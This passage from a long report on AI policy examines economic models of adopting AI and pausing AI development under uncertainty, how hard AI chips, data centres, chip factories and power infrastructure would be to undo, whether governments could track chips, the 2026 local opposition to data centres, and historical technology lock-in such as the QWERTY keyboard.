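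The weakest assumption is that people can learn about the risk without using the technology. In the example, no sector uses it for 18 years, yet in that time the estimated probability of disaster falls from 20% to about 9%. It is hard to see what people would have observed to become so much more confident. Acemoglu and Lensman reply that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption, which is plausible for some harms. They also acknowledge that early adoption might help people learn, and that this could justify experiments in a few sectors.

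### When only use reveals the harm

The economist Joshua Gans makes the opposite assumption in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024). In his model, a planner chooses how much AI to adopt in each of two periods. Each unit of adoption brings a benefit b. AI is harmful with probability μ, in which case each unit also does damage d, which is larger than b. The probability of discovering the harm in the first period equals the share of full adoption reached in that period, so it rises from zero with no adoption to one with full adoption.

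If the planner can reverse the decision, full adoption in the first period is worth

b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b

where δ is now the discount factor. The first two terms are the average result in the first period. The last is the value of carrying on if AI proves harmless, and it is positive because the planner stops if AI proves harmful. A planner may therefore accept an expected loss at first in order to find out.

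The table below shows the best share of adoption in the first period when b is 1, d is 4 and δ is 0.9. The figures are invented. The last column assumes that if AI is harmful, laboratory research has a 50% chance of discovering the harm, however little AI is in use. The results are calculated directly from Gans's payoffs because some of the formulas in the January 2024 version of the paper don't follow from them.

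| Probability that AI is harmful | No news expected | Learning by doing, reversible | Learning by doing, irreversible | Learning by waiting, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 20% | 100% | 100% | 69% | 0% |
| 28% | 0% | 100% | 42% | 0% |
| 35% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

At a 20% chance of harm, AI looks beneficial on average. If adoption is irreversible and laboratory research may reveal the harm, the planner should wait, much as Acemoglu and Lensman recommend. If only use can reveal it, the planner should set adoption at 69%. At a 28% chance, AI looks harmful on average, and a planner who expected to learn nothing more would reject it. A planner who learns by doing should still set adoption at 42%, because the information is worth more than the expected loss. The prospect of learning by doing therefore makes optimists more cautious, but it also leads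 some pessimists to adopt AI they would otherwise reject. At a 35% chance, AI is worth trying only if the planner can reverse adoption.

Gans concludes that a pause isn't necessarily the cautious choice. Laboratory research works well for drugs and building materials, which behave much the same after release, but less well when the harm depends on how people respond. A new social media algorithm may look harmless in a short test and still change people's behaviour once millions use it.

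In *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, a Project Syndicate commentary from the same year, Gans accepts that a pause may be advisable but wants the case for it to rest on more than speculation. He would prefer more small experiments, which could reveal harms early enough to limit them. He also wants to make adoption easier to reverse, possibly by changing institutions and infrastructure. The table strongly supports this second proposal, since a reversible technology is worth adopting in full in every row.

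Small experiments are harder to justify with the model. If the chance of discovering harm is proportional to scale, a trial covering 1% of the economy has only a 1% chance of revealing it. Small trials are worthwhile only if the first users reveal much more than later ones do. That seems likely for a tutoring program that discourages students, because a few schools would show the problem. It seems unlikely for harms that appear only when almost everyone uses AI, such as mass unemployment.

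Gans also has in mind harms that society can survive and respond to, such as job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks. Learning by doing works poorly for harms that would leave nobody able to act on the lesson. His model has a single planner, although in practice countries can learn from each other's adoption. He notes that the chance to learn from others usually leads to too little learning, because nobody wants to run the risky trial for everyone else's benefit.

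### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

People learn both by waiting and by doing, and *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models both. In the model, a firm chooses a technology's level of development or deployment at each date. The firm can raise that level or hold it steady, but can't lower it. Information arrives as the level rises and as time passes, and some of it requires both. For example, a side effect might appear only after many people have used a product for several years.

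The firm knows at least as much as the regulator. It is also more eager to scale up than society would like, either because it gains disproportionately if the technology is good or because others bear much of the harm if the technology is bad. The regulator doesn't know exactly what the firm knows or how eager the firm is. The regulator can use caps, taxes or any other rule that depends on what the firm has done so far.

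Koh and Sanguanmoo propose an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far a firm may scale up the technology. At each date, the regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it were in charge of the technology and had only its own information. The firm pays nothing for staying at or below the cap. The regulator raises the cap after good news and leaves it in place after bad news, which is the most anyone can do when the level can't come down.

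Their first theorem is that no rule has a better worst case than the adaptive speed limit, where the worst case is the combination of the firm's private information and preferences that is worst for society. The firm might know nothing the regulator doesn't. The regulator could then do no better than follow its own preferred path, so no rule can guarantee society more than it would get from that path. The speed limit never gives society less. If the firm scales up to the cap, society gets the regulator's path. If the firm stays below the cap, it must have seen bad news or want to keep the option of staying low. Because the firm is keener to scale up than society is, anything that persuades it to hold back is an even better reason for society to want restraint.

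The second theorem identifies which rules a regulator would keep if it were free to change them. This matters because a firm that expects the rule to change may speed up or slow down to influence the next one. When the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only one of the rules with the best worst case that the regulator would never want to replace. All the rules with the best worst case must have the same cap and let the firm reach it without a net penalty, so they differ only in their payments. Some of the alternatives would make stopping early more expensive than going on to the cap. A regulator would later want to remove that pressure, because a firm that wants to stop early probably has a good reason.

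The guarantee covers uncertainty about the firm, but the cap still depends on the regulator's own beliefs about the technology. A regulator that thinks AI is probably safe might follow the theorem and set a cap so high that it never affects anyone, while a worried one might follow it and hardly let the level rise. So the model supports a particular kind of rule but doesn't show how strict it should be. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave that question, along with monitoring and enforcement, to democratic debate.

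They also write that "perhaps we are still some distance from warranting any policy action". They think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments was premature, because more powerful systems have since caused no significant harm and scaling them up has taught people a great deal. How much people have learned from scaling is good evidence that learning by doing matters for AI. The lack of significant harm is a weaker reason, because even if the letter's signatories had put the risk of serious harm at 20%, they would have expected no such harm four times out of five.

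Koh and Sanguanmoo also consider that delay gives people time to make a technology safer, for example through safety research or new laws. In their model, a harmful technology becomes harmless at some rate, which may be lower when the technology is already at a high level. The adaptive speed limit is still the best rule, but the regulator now has a reason to hold the cap down even if it expects to learn nothing about whether the technology is dangerous.

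The model has only one firm and one regulator, which is a serious limitation for AI because firms in a race can have much worse incentives. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) analyses a race to build artificial general intelligence in which a catastrophe would hurt every firm equally, whoever caused it. When a firm compares moving first with letting a rival move first, that harm cancels out, so making the catastrophe worse doesn't give the firm more reason to wait. If a regulator controls only some of the firms, even an ideal speed limit might mostly change who wins.

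### Trying AI before committing to it

The models so far are about what is best for society. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) is about what is best for a single firm that wants to use AI in its own business. The firm can install a full system now, run a small pilot, or wait. A full system earns money immediately, but its cost is sunk and it may benefit only partly from later improvements in AI. A pilot earns nothing directly, but the firm learns how to use AI. Waiting costs nothing, but the firm learns nothing about its own operations. After a pilot or a wait, the firm sees how good AI has become and then decides whether to install a full system.

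Tewari's illustrative figures show how the best choice changes. They set today's AI quality at 1, and the last three columns give each choice's expected value to the firm.

| Expected AI quality next period | Share of the improvement that a system installed now would capture | Install now | Pilot | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 20% | −0.098 | 0.117 | 0.014 |
| 1.8 | 80% | 0.358 | 0.117 | 0.014 |
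| 2.4 | 20% | 0.016 | 0.726 | 0.160 |
| 2.4 | 90% | 0.947 | 0.726 | 0.160 |

When a system captures only 20% of later improvements, raising expected quality from 1.8 to 2.4 adds 0.11 to the value of installing now and 0.61 to the value of a pilot. Faster progress therefore makes AI more valuable but makes installing now less attractive relative to a pilot. If the system is easy to upgrade, installing now is better. Greater uncertainty about future quality raises the value of piloting and waiting, because the firm can decline to install a system if AI disappoints. The added uncertainty doesn't change the expected value of installing now, which depends only on average future quality.

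A pilot is worthwhile only if what the firm learns is worth more than the pilot costs, so the knowledge must still be useful after the underlying AI model changes. A polished demonstration built around one model may teach the firm very little that lasts.

The model's numbers are not estimates from real firms. Tewari assumes that the firm knows in advance how much it will learn from a pilot. The model accounts for competition only through a simple adjustment to the cost of delay, and it omits harm to anyone outside the firm. Tewari works for an investment firm that specialises in AI and may hold investments affected by these questions.

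The distinction between a pilot and a full commitment is still useful for society's choice, because it shows that caution need not mean doing nothing. But the firm's reason for waiting doesn't apply to everyone at once, because the firm can wait for better AI only while other companies are building it. In the model, AI improves at the same rate whatever the firm does, so a good reason for customers to delay buying is not necessarily a good reason for developers to delay construction.

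### From using AI to building for it

Acemoglu and Lensman, Gans, and Koh and Sanguanmoo all treat the use or level of a technology as potentially irreversible. A data centre is instead an input, which raises the maximum speed at which the level of AI can increase.

This difference can reverse the conclusion. If regulators could enforce a perfect speed limit on AI, extra data centres would do no harm beyond their cost and local effects, and they would let developers scale up quickly if the news turned out to be good. Building more infrastructure would then only add options. So these models don't establish the fourth premise of the argument for caution, that building now removes options people would otherwise have later.

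A few recent models treat infrastructure as an input or a stock. In *Power Couple?* (2026), investment in clean power makes electricity cheaper for AI developers, who therefore use more compute. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), households save by installing AI capacity, and the amount they install affects the risk of losses. In one simulation, a loss reduces the next period's capacity by 20%, and the probability of another loss falls from 4.88% to 2.97% before rising again as households rebuild. But in the case the authors solve, all capacity wears out after one period, so nobody is left with equipment they regret installing.

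The economist Li Gan, whose name is easily confused with Gans's, comes closer to the question. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, assumes that

speed of progress = φ(F) × (xK)^ε

where K is the total compute of an AI developer, x is the share it spends on making AI more capable, and F is the capability already reached. The function φ rises with F, because better AI helps with AI research. In Gan's scenario ε is ½, so four times as much compute doubles the speed, as in Cotra's model.

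Compute doubles every six months in this scenario, including during a pause. A developer that normally spends half its compute on capability research could pause for a year, then progress at its original pace using an eighth of its compute and use the rest to serve customers or do safety research. But if it went back to spending half, it would progress faster than before. Gan calculates that a year's pause at the start would reduce the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points even if safety research achieved nothing, because the developer would later spend less time at each dangerous level. This assumes that the total danger from advancing is the same at any speed. If a sudden jump is more dangerous than a gradual rise, the faster catch-up could make the pause harmful.

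More compute also has a drawback for agreements between countries. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, finds that as compute grows during a pause, countries have less time to respond if a rival secretly breaks the pause. In both papers, however, compute grows at the same rate whatever anyone decides, a limitation Gan acknowledges in the first. The models can therefore show what extra compute does during a pause, but not whether people should stop adding it.

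To answer that question, a model would first need to treat infrastructure as a stock that people choose to build:

K next year = K this year − equipment that wears out + new construction

Construction can't be negative, so people who build too much have to wait for the equipment to wear out or pay to remove it. Construction is less irreversible when the equipment wears out sooner. It also takes time, so people would have to choose how much capacity to build before they had the information that an adaptive speed limit relies on.

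The model would also need a reason why having more infrastructure makes restraint harder. One way to include this is to let extra construction raise the probability that a limit on AI fails after bad news. Call this increase Δh. If p is the probability of bad news, L the loss when the limit fails and ΔG the gain from having the equipment ready when the news is good, building early is better when

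(1 − p)ΔG > p × Δh × L

In the data-centre example from the previous section, p is 0.2, L is 300 and the gain from avoiding a year's delay is 10. With these values, building early is better if it raises the chance of failure by less than about 13 percentage points. Nobody has estimated Δh for real AI infrastructure, and it probably depends on who owns the equipment and how much of it already exists.

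Finally, the model would have to distinguish what people learn by building data centres from what they learn by using AI. Engineers learn about concrete and power supplies while building a data centre, but almost nothing about the risks of AI. Learning by doing about those risks comes from training and running models. Gans's argument therefore supports new construction only to the extent that too few existing chips are available for the experiments that would reveal the risks.

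## How hard would AI infrastructure be to undo once built?

Using the stock equation in the last section requires knowing how quickly AI equipment wears out and how much it would cost to get rid of the rest early. The answers are very different for chips, buildings, chip factories and power plants, and they also depend on who is changing course. A single company that regrets building can sell or rent out its equipment, often at a good price. But if governments restricted AI everywhere, the usual buyers would disappear and the same equipment would be worth much less.

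### Chips and the buildings that house them

AI chips go out of date within years. Company accounts give a rough guide to how many, because they spread the cost of a server over the time the company expects to use it. In 2025 Amazon cut that period from six years to five for some of its servers, citing the pace of progress in AI, while Meta lengthened its period to five and a half years. These are forecasts of when a server will stop being worth running, which may be well before it breaks. Old chips can stay in use much longer if newer ones are scarce.

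A company that no longer needs its chips can pass them on fairly easily. Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* notes that the chips that train AI models also work well for running them, and cites SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre as an example. Anthropic agreed to use all of the data centre's capacity, more than 300 megawatts and 220,000 Nvidia chips, and expected access within a month.

AI chips are worth much less for other uses. Scientists can run simulations on them, but that demand is small compared with the hundreds of billions of dollars that AI companies spend each year. If owners had to stop using their chips for AI, the chips would probably lose most of their value.

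Switching chips off is technically simple. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026), a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, looks at how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. Barnett suggests that, as a last resort, countries could power down or disconnect their chips and let inspectors from rival countries confirm it. The main loss would be the income and services the chips would have provided. Partly for that reason, Barnett would rather let existing models keep running under supervision.

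Governments could also leave existing chips alone and stop companies from replacing them. If every chip lasted exactly five years, the last one would wear out five years after purchases ended. But total computing power would fall slowly at first if purchases had been growing, because most of the chips would be new. The table compares level purchases with purchases whose computing power had doubled every year.

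| Years since purchases stopped | Compute left if purchases had been level | Compute left if purchases had doubled yearly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 97% |
| 2 | 60% | 90% |
| 3 | 40% | 77% |
| 4 | 20% | 52% |
| 5 | 0% | 0% |

The last column is closer to recent experience, since the four largest American buyers raised their capital spending by 84% in a year and newer chips provide more computing power per dollar. On these assumptions, compute would take about four years to fall by half, or longer if owners who couldn't buy new chips kept their old ones running.

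The buildings last much longer than the chips. Interconnected, a newsletter about technology and investment, quotes Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, telling investors in 2026 that the company can earn money from a data centre for "30-plus years" without paying the start-up costs again. That is long enough for six sets of five-year chips. But Jassy has an interest in making the spending look durable, and some buildings may become unsuitable for AI much sooner. *Pop goes the compute?* (Owen, 2026), a construction lawyer's guide to data-centre contracts, notes that a rack of current AI chips can draw up to 200 kilowatts, more than ten times the average. Tenants may leave a building that can't supply enough power and cooling for the next generation of chips.

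An AI data centre without enough AI customers can become an ordinary one. Owen recommends contracts that let the owner convert halls to general computing, or rent them to several smaller customers, if less than half of the capacity is in use for a sustained period. Owners can also buy prefabricated sections in stages and cancel any they don't need. This advice is for people signing new contracts, so it is weak evidence of how easily owners could convert existing sites.

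Short chip lives weaken the argument for caution somewhat, because owners must decide every few years whether to buy new chips, and each decision is a chance to stop. But past construction makes the next purchase more attractive. Suppose the land, building and power connection for a site cost 40 and a set of chips costs 60. A company starting from nothing will build only if it expects to earn more than 100 after running costs. A company whose chips have worn out needs to earn only 60 from the next set, because it has already paid for everything else. If both expect to earn 80, the first company won't build a site, but the second will buy new chips for the one it has.

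Replacement chips will usually be more powerful, so a site can gain compute without using more electricity. A town that approves a data centre is therefore approving a place where adding compute will be relatively cheap for decades, rather than a fixed amount of compute.

### Chip factories and power plants

Chip factories are easier to stop than to restart. A factory needs complete, tested production lines, service engineers, spare parts and constant adjustment, according to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026), and making chips can take more than a thousand steps. If a factory stood idle for years, its staff would find other jobs and its suppliers other customers. A government that closed advanced factories to keep its options open might be unable to reopen them quickly.

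Halting AI chip production would not necessarily close the factories, because many of them have other customers. *Measured from the feed* (2026), a paper on the growth of AI video, cites figures for Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, the four largest designers of AI chips. In 2025 they took only about 12% of the world's production of advanced logic chips, which do the calculations, but about 90% of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips rely on and about 90% of the capacity for advanced packaging, which joins memory and logic together. Without AI, a typical logic factory would lose a modest share of its orders, while a packaging plant might lose nearly all of them. Memory makers could switch some production back to ordinary memory. The 12% will probably rise considerably as AI chips move to newer manufacturing processes, so logic factories are becoming more dependent on AI too.

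Power plants and grid connections last longest. A gas plant usually runs for 30 years or more, and power lines can last longer still, whereas chips age quickly. But power plants are easy to reuse, unlike chips, which have few uses outside AI. If a data centre closed, its supplier could sell the power to homes, factories or owners of electric cars, as long as the grid could carry it to them. A power plant's long life is therefore weaker evidence of lock-in to AI than it first appears. For gas plants, it is much better evidence of lock-in to fossil fuels, because a plant that loses its data centre may keep burning gas for other customers.

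Reuse may still be expensive for households. *Data center energy constraints and moratoriums are mounting* (Korolov, 2026) cites research from four universities projecting that data centres will raise average American electricity costs by 6–29% by 2030, and by as much as 57% in some states. Those increases would come while the data centres were running. If they closed before they had paid for the power lines built to serve them, the remaining customers might have to pay the rest. Interconnected quotes an activist in Saline, Michigan, who fears this and also worries that her town would have to clean up the abandoned buildings.

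A data centre's on-site generators are easier to remove than a power plant, but removing them can still be slow. In July 2026, SpaceX's AI business estimated that it would need a year to remove all the gas turbines it had installed without permits at its data centre in Mississippi (Campbell, 2026, *SpaceXAI says it will take a year to fully remove unpermitted gas*).

### Debt, contracts and who would bear the loss

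AI companies increasingly build with borrowed money. By Interconnected's count, Meta, Google, Amazon and Oracle issued almost $200 billion of bonds between January and early August 2026, up from a little over $100 billion in all of 2025 and almost nothing three years earlier. In the second quarter of 2026, Google's free cash flow was negative for the first time since it went public in 2004. A company that has borrowed to buy chips still owes the money after it switches them off. If the loan lasts longer than the chips, the company will have to repay part of it from other income.

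Some companies have also promised far in advance to buy chips. Peake's *AI Chip Architectures* notes that OpenAI and Meta have each committed to 6 gigawatts of chips from AMD, Nvidia's main rival. Each commitment is about 20 times the capacity that Anthropic gained at Colossus 1. The short life of today's chips doesn't make these commitments easier to escape, because they cover chips not yet delivered.

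The companies that decide how to use AI chips are often not the ones that would lose money if the chips went unused. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* finds that most developers of the most advanced AI do not own the chips they use. Most of the world's AI compute belongs to the hyperscalers, the technology giants that run the largest data centres, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. Anthropic, for example, runs its models on more than a million Amazon-designed chips, according to Peake. If Anthropic stopped using them, Amazon would have to find another customer or bear any loss not covered by what Anthropic still owed under its contract.

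Part of the loss would fall on investors who own neither chips nor AI models. Owen explains that the companies commissioning data centres usually pay only for the early stages themselves. They raise most of the rest from outside, largely by selling securities backed by expected rent from future tenants. If the tenants leave, those securities lose value. Selling them spreads the risk, but it also gives more people a financial reason to oppose a halt.

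Owen describes clauses in construction contracts that let the client cancel a project even if the contractor has done nothing wrong. The client will want to pay only the contractor's costs of leaving the site and a small share of its lost profit, while the contractor will want its whole investment back and perhaps compensation for further losses. Owen also suggests splitting a project into stages so that the client can stop before each large payment. Design and surveys would come first, then site preparation and connection to utilities, then the main building.

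Equipment shortages can make an AI infrastructure project expensive to cancel even before there is anything on the site. Waiting times for custom components have at least doubled, so companies place binding orders for transformers, generators and chillers before the main construction contract begins.

The newsletter Interconnected warns that local bans could themselves cause a financial crash. Chips earn nothing until they are in a building with power, so a delay means companies pay interest for longer without revenue to cover it. If a chip has a useful life of five years, a year in storage wastes about a fifth of it. The newsletter gives no example of a company that has failed this way, and it argues that AI investments are paying off, with Google's cloud business growing by more than 80% a year. But a pause in construction would still be expensive for companies that have already bought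 their chips.

A crash would not necessarily reduce the amount of AI in use. If a data-centre company went bankrupt, its creditors would sell the chips at a discount. The new owner, having paid much less for them, could profitably offer AI services at prices that would have ruined the old one. So a crash might stop new construction for years while most of the existing equipment kept running.

### Could governments find the chips?

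To switch off or supervise AI chips, governments would first have to know where the chips are. Large AI data centres are hard to hide. Epoch AI's *Data centers* estimates the power, compute and cost of the largest ones from satellite images and permits. Sales are also fairly concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Google and Oracle accounted for about half of Nvidia's revenue from its leading AI chips in 2023–2025. Smuggled chips would be the hardest to trace, and Epoch AI's estimates for China do not explicitly count them.

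New chips are easier to track because production depends heavily on TSMC and ASML. TSMC also dominates advanced packaging, and only three companies make high-bandwidth memory. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), this concentration makes it feasible to track or even halt production, and nobody could currently make the most advanced AI chips in a secret factory. The paper draws on work by Sastry and colleagues, who argued in 2024 that compute is unusually easy to govern because it is easier than data and algorithms to detect, measure and keep from people who shouldn't have it.

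The AI Futures Project, a team of forecasters, has written a scenario called Plan A in which the United States and China agree to control AI chips together. The forecasters think the two countries could find 98.5% of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Most of these are in data centres too big to hide, and inspectors could trace the others through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. The scenario assumes that a country cheating as much as it could would hide the remaining 1.5%.

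The higher estimate comes from a paper on a "hardwired" pause, in which factories would stop making chips that can train AI. Krueger (2026), one of its authors, writes in *The midterms weren't really about data centers* that more than 99.9% of existing chips "could be located and governed". This is a stronger claim than saying the chips could be found, because it implies that some authority could also control how their owners use them.

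One percentage leaves at least 15 times as many chips missing as the other, although the two look similar. If the world had 20 million AI chips, an illustrative figure, 1.5% would be 300,000 and 0.1% would be 20,000. Barnett suggests that training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, so even 20,000 missing chips could matter if one group secretly gathered them. Astral Codex Ten applies the 98.5% estimate to both chips and computing power, which is correct only if the hidden chips are of average power.

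Neither figure is very reliable, and nobody has tested either one by trying to find the chips. In *Additional research for Plan A*, the AI Futures Project calls its modelling of secret projects a best guess and says its team members had different intuitions about it. Krueger campaigns for a halt to AI development, which a high estimate makes look more practical.

Governments could trace most AI chips now, partly because they would be starting early, but the share they could find will probably fall over time. Most compute is still in a few large data centres, but Barnett notes that the number of chips in smaller countries is growing quickly and that smuggled chips leave no formal records. Barnett thinks that a wide spread of chips might be effectively irreversible, and that nobody knows how much spread would be too much. Krueger and others who want to dismantle existing chips and factories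 expect this to become less effective the longer governments wait.

Finding every chip would not undo what people had already done with the chips. Barnett rates 15 developments by how hard they would be to reverse. Losing track of existing chips or of new production is rated "difficult" to reverse. The five developments that Barnett considers almost impossible to reverse all concern algorithms or models, and include better training methods and the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model. These are one researcher's judgements, but the reasoning is sound. The weights of the best openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and no country can reliably prove to another that it has deleted every copy.

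### Political support and opposition

Even if governments could find the chips, they might not want to switch them off. Barnett argues that as AI becomes part of the economy, the armed forces and daily life, the immediate drawbacks of restraint will become more obvious to voters. Barnett rates dependence on AI as difficult to reverse, but the political influence of AI companies as reversible.

AI companies and their investors spend money on politics. Meta and OpenAI have each spent heavily to oppose AI regulation, according to *Big Tech's Data Center Assumptions Are Unraveling* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026). In the 2026 midterm elections, a network of groups linked to Leading the Future spent millions of dollars on races across the country. Its funders include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The network achieved little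 with the money, Ruddock (2026) reports in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*.

On 3 November 2026 American voters also decided 41 local ballot measures about data centres, and 40 of the results went against the industry. Ohio had 21 of the measures, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). Granville, Piqua and several other Ohio communities banned data centres outright, while Sunbury and three others banned those that use more than 25 megawatts. A community in Wisconsin will now require a public vote on any development costing more than $450 million. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial projects. Trapnell counts ten states with measures and Ruddock counts thirteen, but both report that the industry lost almost everywhere.

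The ballot results probably overstate national opposition to data centres. Some of the measures were only advisory, and opponents are most likely to get a measure onto the ballot where they are already well organised. For example, the campaign group Conserve Ohio backed restrictions in ten cities and villages and won in all of them. But national polls show a similar trend. In a survey Korolov cites, 71% of Americans opposed building data centres in their area, up from 42% a year earlier.

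Local governments have moved quickly too. Interconnected's tracker showed 55 active moratoriums in April 2026 and 183 by early August. Korolov, citing the same tracker, gives 127 in addition to New York's, possibly from an older count. In July, New York became the first state to impose a statewide moratorium, which lasts a year, and it plans to study energy demand during that time. Earlier in the year, Maine came within one House vote of a statewide ban, according to Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026). The incoming governors of Texas, Georgia and Maine have called for pauses in construction.

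Krueger reads the November results as support for a pause on AI itself, and there is some evidence for this. In an Associated Press–NORC poll quoted in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026), 64% of Americans thought that AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. But Korolov identifies energy costs as the main reason for opposition to data centres, and Ruddock emphasises electricity bills, tax breaks and the cost of living. Voters with those worries have little reason to want a data centre in another state to close.

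These votes are still good evidence against the strongest claim about political lock-in, that AI companies have become too rich and important for anyone to refuse them. They are much weaker evidence that people would shut down existing infrastructure.

### Blocking a new site and closing a working one

Opponents have stopped or delayed many projects in 2026. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) gives figures for the second quarter, and McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026) gives figures for the third.

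| Quarter of 2026 | Projects | Planned investment | What the figures count |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 75 | about $130 billion | projects that local opponents blocked or delayed |
| Second | 45 | $68 billion | projects that local opponents blocked or delayed |
| Third | 16 | $64 billion | cancellations after community opposition |

The third-quarter figure of 16 comes from a different organisation than the earlier 45 and leaves out delays, so the fall doesn't mean that opposition weakened. By that organisation's count, cancellations more than doubled from seven a year earlier. Local governments formally refused seven of the 16 projects and stopped four more with zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five.

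Blocking a planned data centre shows little about how hard it would be to close a working one. When a project is blocked, the company loses what it has spent on land, design and early orders, but it may be able to build somewhere else, and the town misses out on new jobs and taxes. Closing a working data centre would take away jobs and taxes that people already depend on, interrupt services for customers and leave lenders with an asset that earns nothing. Ohio has more than 200 working data centres, and the measures that passed there in November were about construction.

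There seems to be no clear example yet of a government permanently closing a working AI data centre. The nearest case concerns the gas turbines that power SpaceX's Colossus 2. Plaintiffs have sued to shut them down because they lack the necessary permits. According to TMTPost's *SpaceX旗下Colossus数据中心遭关停令，450亿美元协议面临风险*, the suit could endanger part of a $45 billion contract between SpaceX and Anthropic.

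In June 2026 the federal Justice Department intervened on xAI's side in a lawsuit over gas turbines at the company's data centre (DiGangi, 2026, *DOJ intervenes on behalf of xAI in data center gas turbine lawsuit*). The Defense Department called the data centre critical to national security and disclosed that the armed forces had used Grok, xAI's AI model, in the Iran war. So an AI site can gain powerful protectors soon after it opens. Even so, a judge has since refused to dismiss the case, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*.

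*SpaceX AI in talks with Mississippi regulators over data center issues* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Mississippi has also sought $6.1 million in fines from the company for construction without the right permits, plus $25,000 a day. After a year, the penalties would total about $15 million, or 0.03% of the value of the Anthropic contract. Penalties that small are unlikely to close a profitable site. A court order against the turbines would threaten the site much more, but the company could keep its chips and run them on power from a legal source.

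Data centres are physically vulnerable. In March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. But closing data centres peacefully is difficult when their owners, customers and sometimes governments want them open.

### How the layers compare

The table roughly rates how hard it would be for governments to take each kind of infrastructure out of AI use without violence. Cost means the total loss, whoever pays. The ratings are judgements based on the evidence above, and they would change if people came to depend more on AI or if chips spread more widely.

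| Layer | Cost of undoing it | Time | Political difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips in large data centres | High, because they have few other uses | Very short to switch off; about five years to go out of date | High once customers and armed forces rely on them |
| Scattered or smuggled chips | Low for each chip, but high for the search | Years, with some chips probably never found | High, because countries would have to accept inspections |
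| Data-centre buildings | Moderate if the owner can convert them | Possibly 30 years or more to wear out | Low before construction, high afterwards |
| Chip factories | Moderate for logic, high for packaging and AI memory | Quick to stop, but perhaps years to restart | High, because the few countries that have them value them greatly |
| Power plants and grid connections | Low if other customers need the power, otherwise high | About a year to remove on-site turbines; decades for a power plant to wear out | Moderate, and higher if households have to pay |
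| Contracts and debt | High, though cancellation clauses can limit it | Months to years | High, because many investors would lose money |
| Dependence on AI services | Unknown, and probably rising | Probably years | High, and likely to grow with use |

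## What do earlier technologies show about lock-in?

Nobody has yet had to remove AI infrastructure on a large scale, so the best evidence on whether people could do it comes from other technologies. Economists and historians have studied how technologies become hard to abandon, and a few governments and companies have abandoned expensive equipment anyway.

### How an early lead can become permanent

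Many technologies get better or cheaper as more people adopt them, because makers gain experience and users benefit from using the same system as others. Economists call this increasing returns to adoption. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) showed that increasing returns can lead an economy to settle on a technology by chance. That technology may not be the best available, and ordinary taxes and subsidies may not be enough to dislodge it.

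In one version of the model, people choose one after another between technologies A and B. Each person takes the one with the higher payoff at that moment, and a technology's payoff depends on how many people have already chosen it. The figures below are Arthur's, as given by the economic historian Puffert in *Path Dependence*.

| Previous adopters of the same technology | 0 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 |
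|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from A | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 18 |
| Payoff from B | 4 | 10 | 16 | 22 | 28 |

The first person would get a payoff of 10 from technology A and 4 from technology B, so they choose A. That raises A's payoff for later adopters but not B's, so everyone else chooses A too. If there are 100 adopters and a technology's payoff rises after every ten, they get 1,450 in total from A, but would have got 1,750 if they had all chosen B.

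Someone could put the group on the better path by paying early adopters to choose B. At the start this would cost about 90, with 6 for each of the first ten people and 3 for each of the next ten. After that, people would choose B without being paid. Once 80 people have chosen A, putting the group on the better path would cost about 400.

Once enough people have chosen A, switching to B might not be worthwhile. If A's payoff keeps rising at the same rate, then after 30 people have chosen A, the next 100 would get 1,750 in total whether they all chose A or all chose B. If more than 30 have already chosen A, the next 100 do better with A, although B would have been the better choice from the start. The best time to intervene was at the beginning, when people knew least about how the payoffs would develop.

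In Arthur's main model, half the people prefer technology A and half prefer B. Once either technology is far enough ahead, even people who would have preferred the other one choose it, so the winner depends on who happens to arrive first. An earlier version of the paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), compares this to an island where cars have just arrived and drivers don't care which side of the road they use. Once enough of them happen to keep to one side, everyone else follows, and a small payment would not persuade any single driver to switch.

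The model is about a choice between technologies, so it matters most to people who may later want a different kind of AI. If developers keep improving the chips and training methods that suit today's models, a safer alternative might never catch up. The model is much less useful to people who may want less AI, because everyone in it has to adopt some technology.

### The keyboard dispute

The best-known example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. According to *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985), the typewriter's inventor, Christopher Sholes, rearranged the keys to stop the metal typebars from jamming. In 1880 there were probably not many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States. Rivals soon sold typewriters without typebars, and some of these had a keyboard designed for convenience. But by the mid-1890s the industry was moving towards QWERTY, just as the mechanical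 reason for it was disappearing.

David attributes this to touch typing, which teachers first developed for QWERTY in the late 1880s. Three conditions then worked together:

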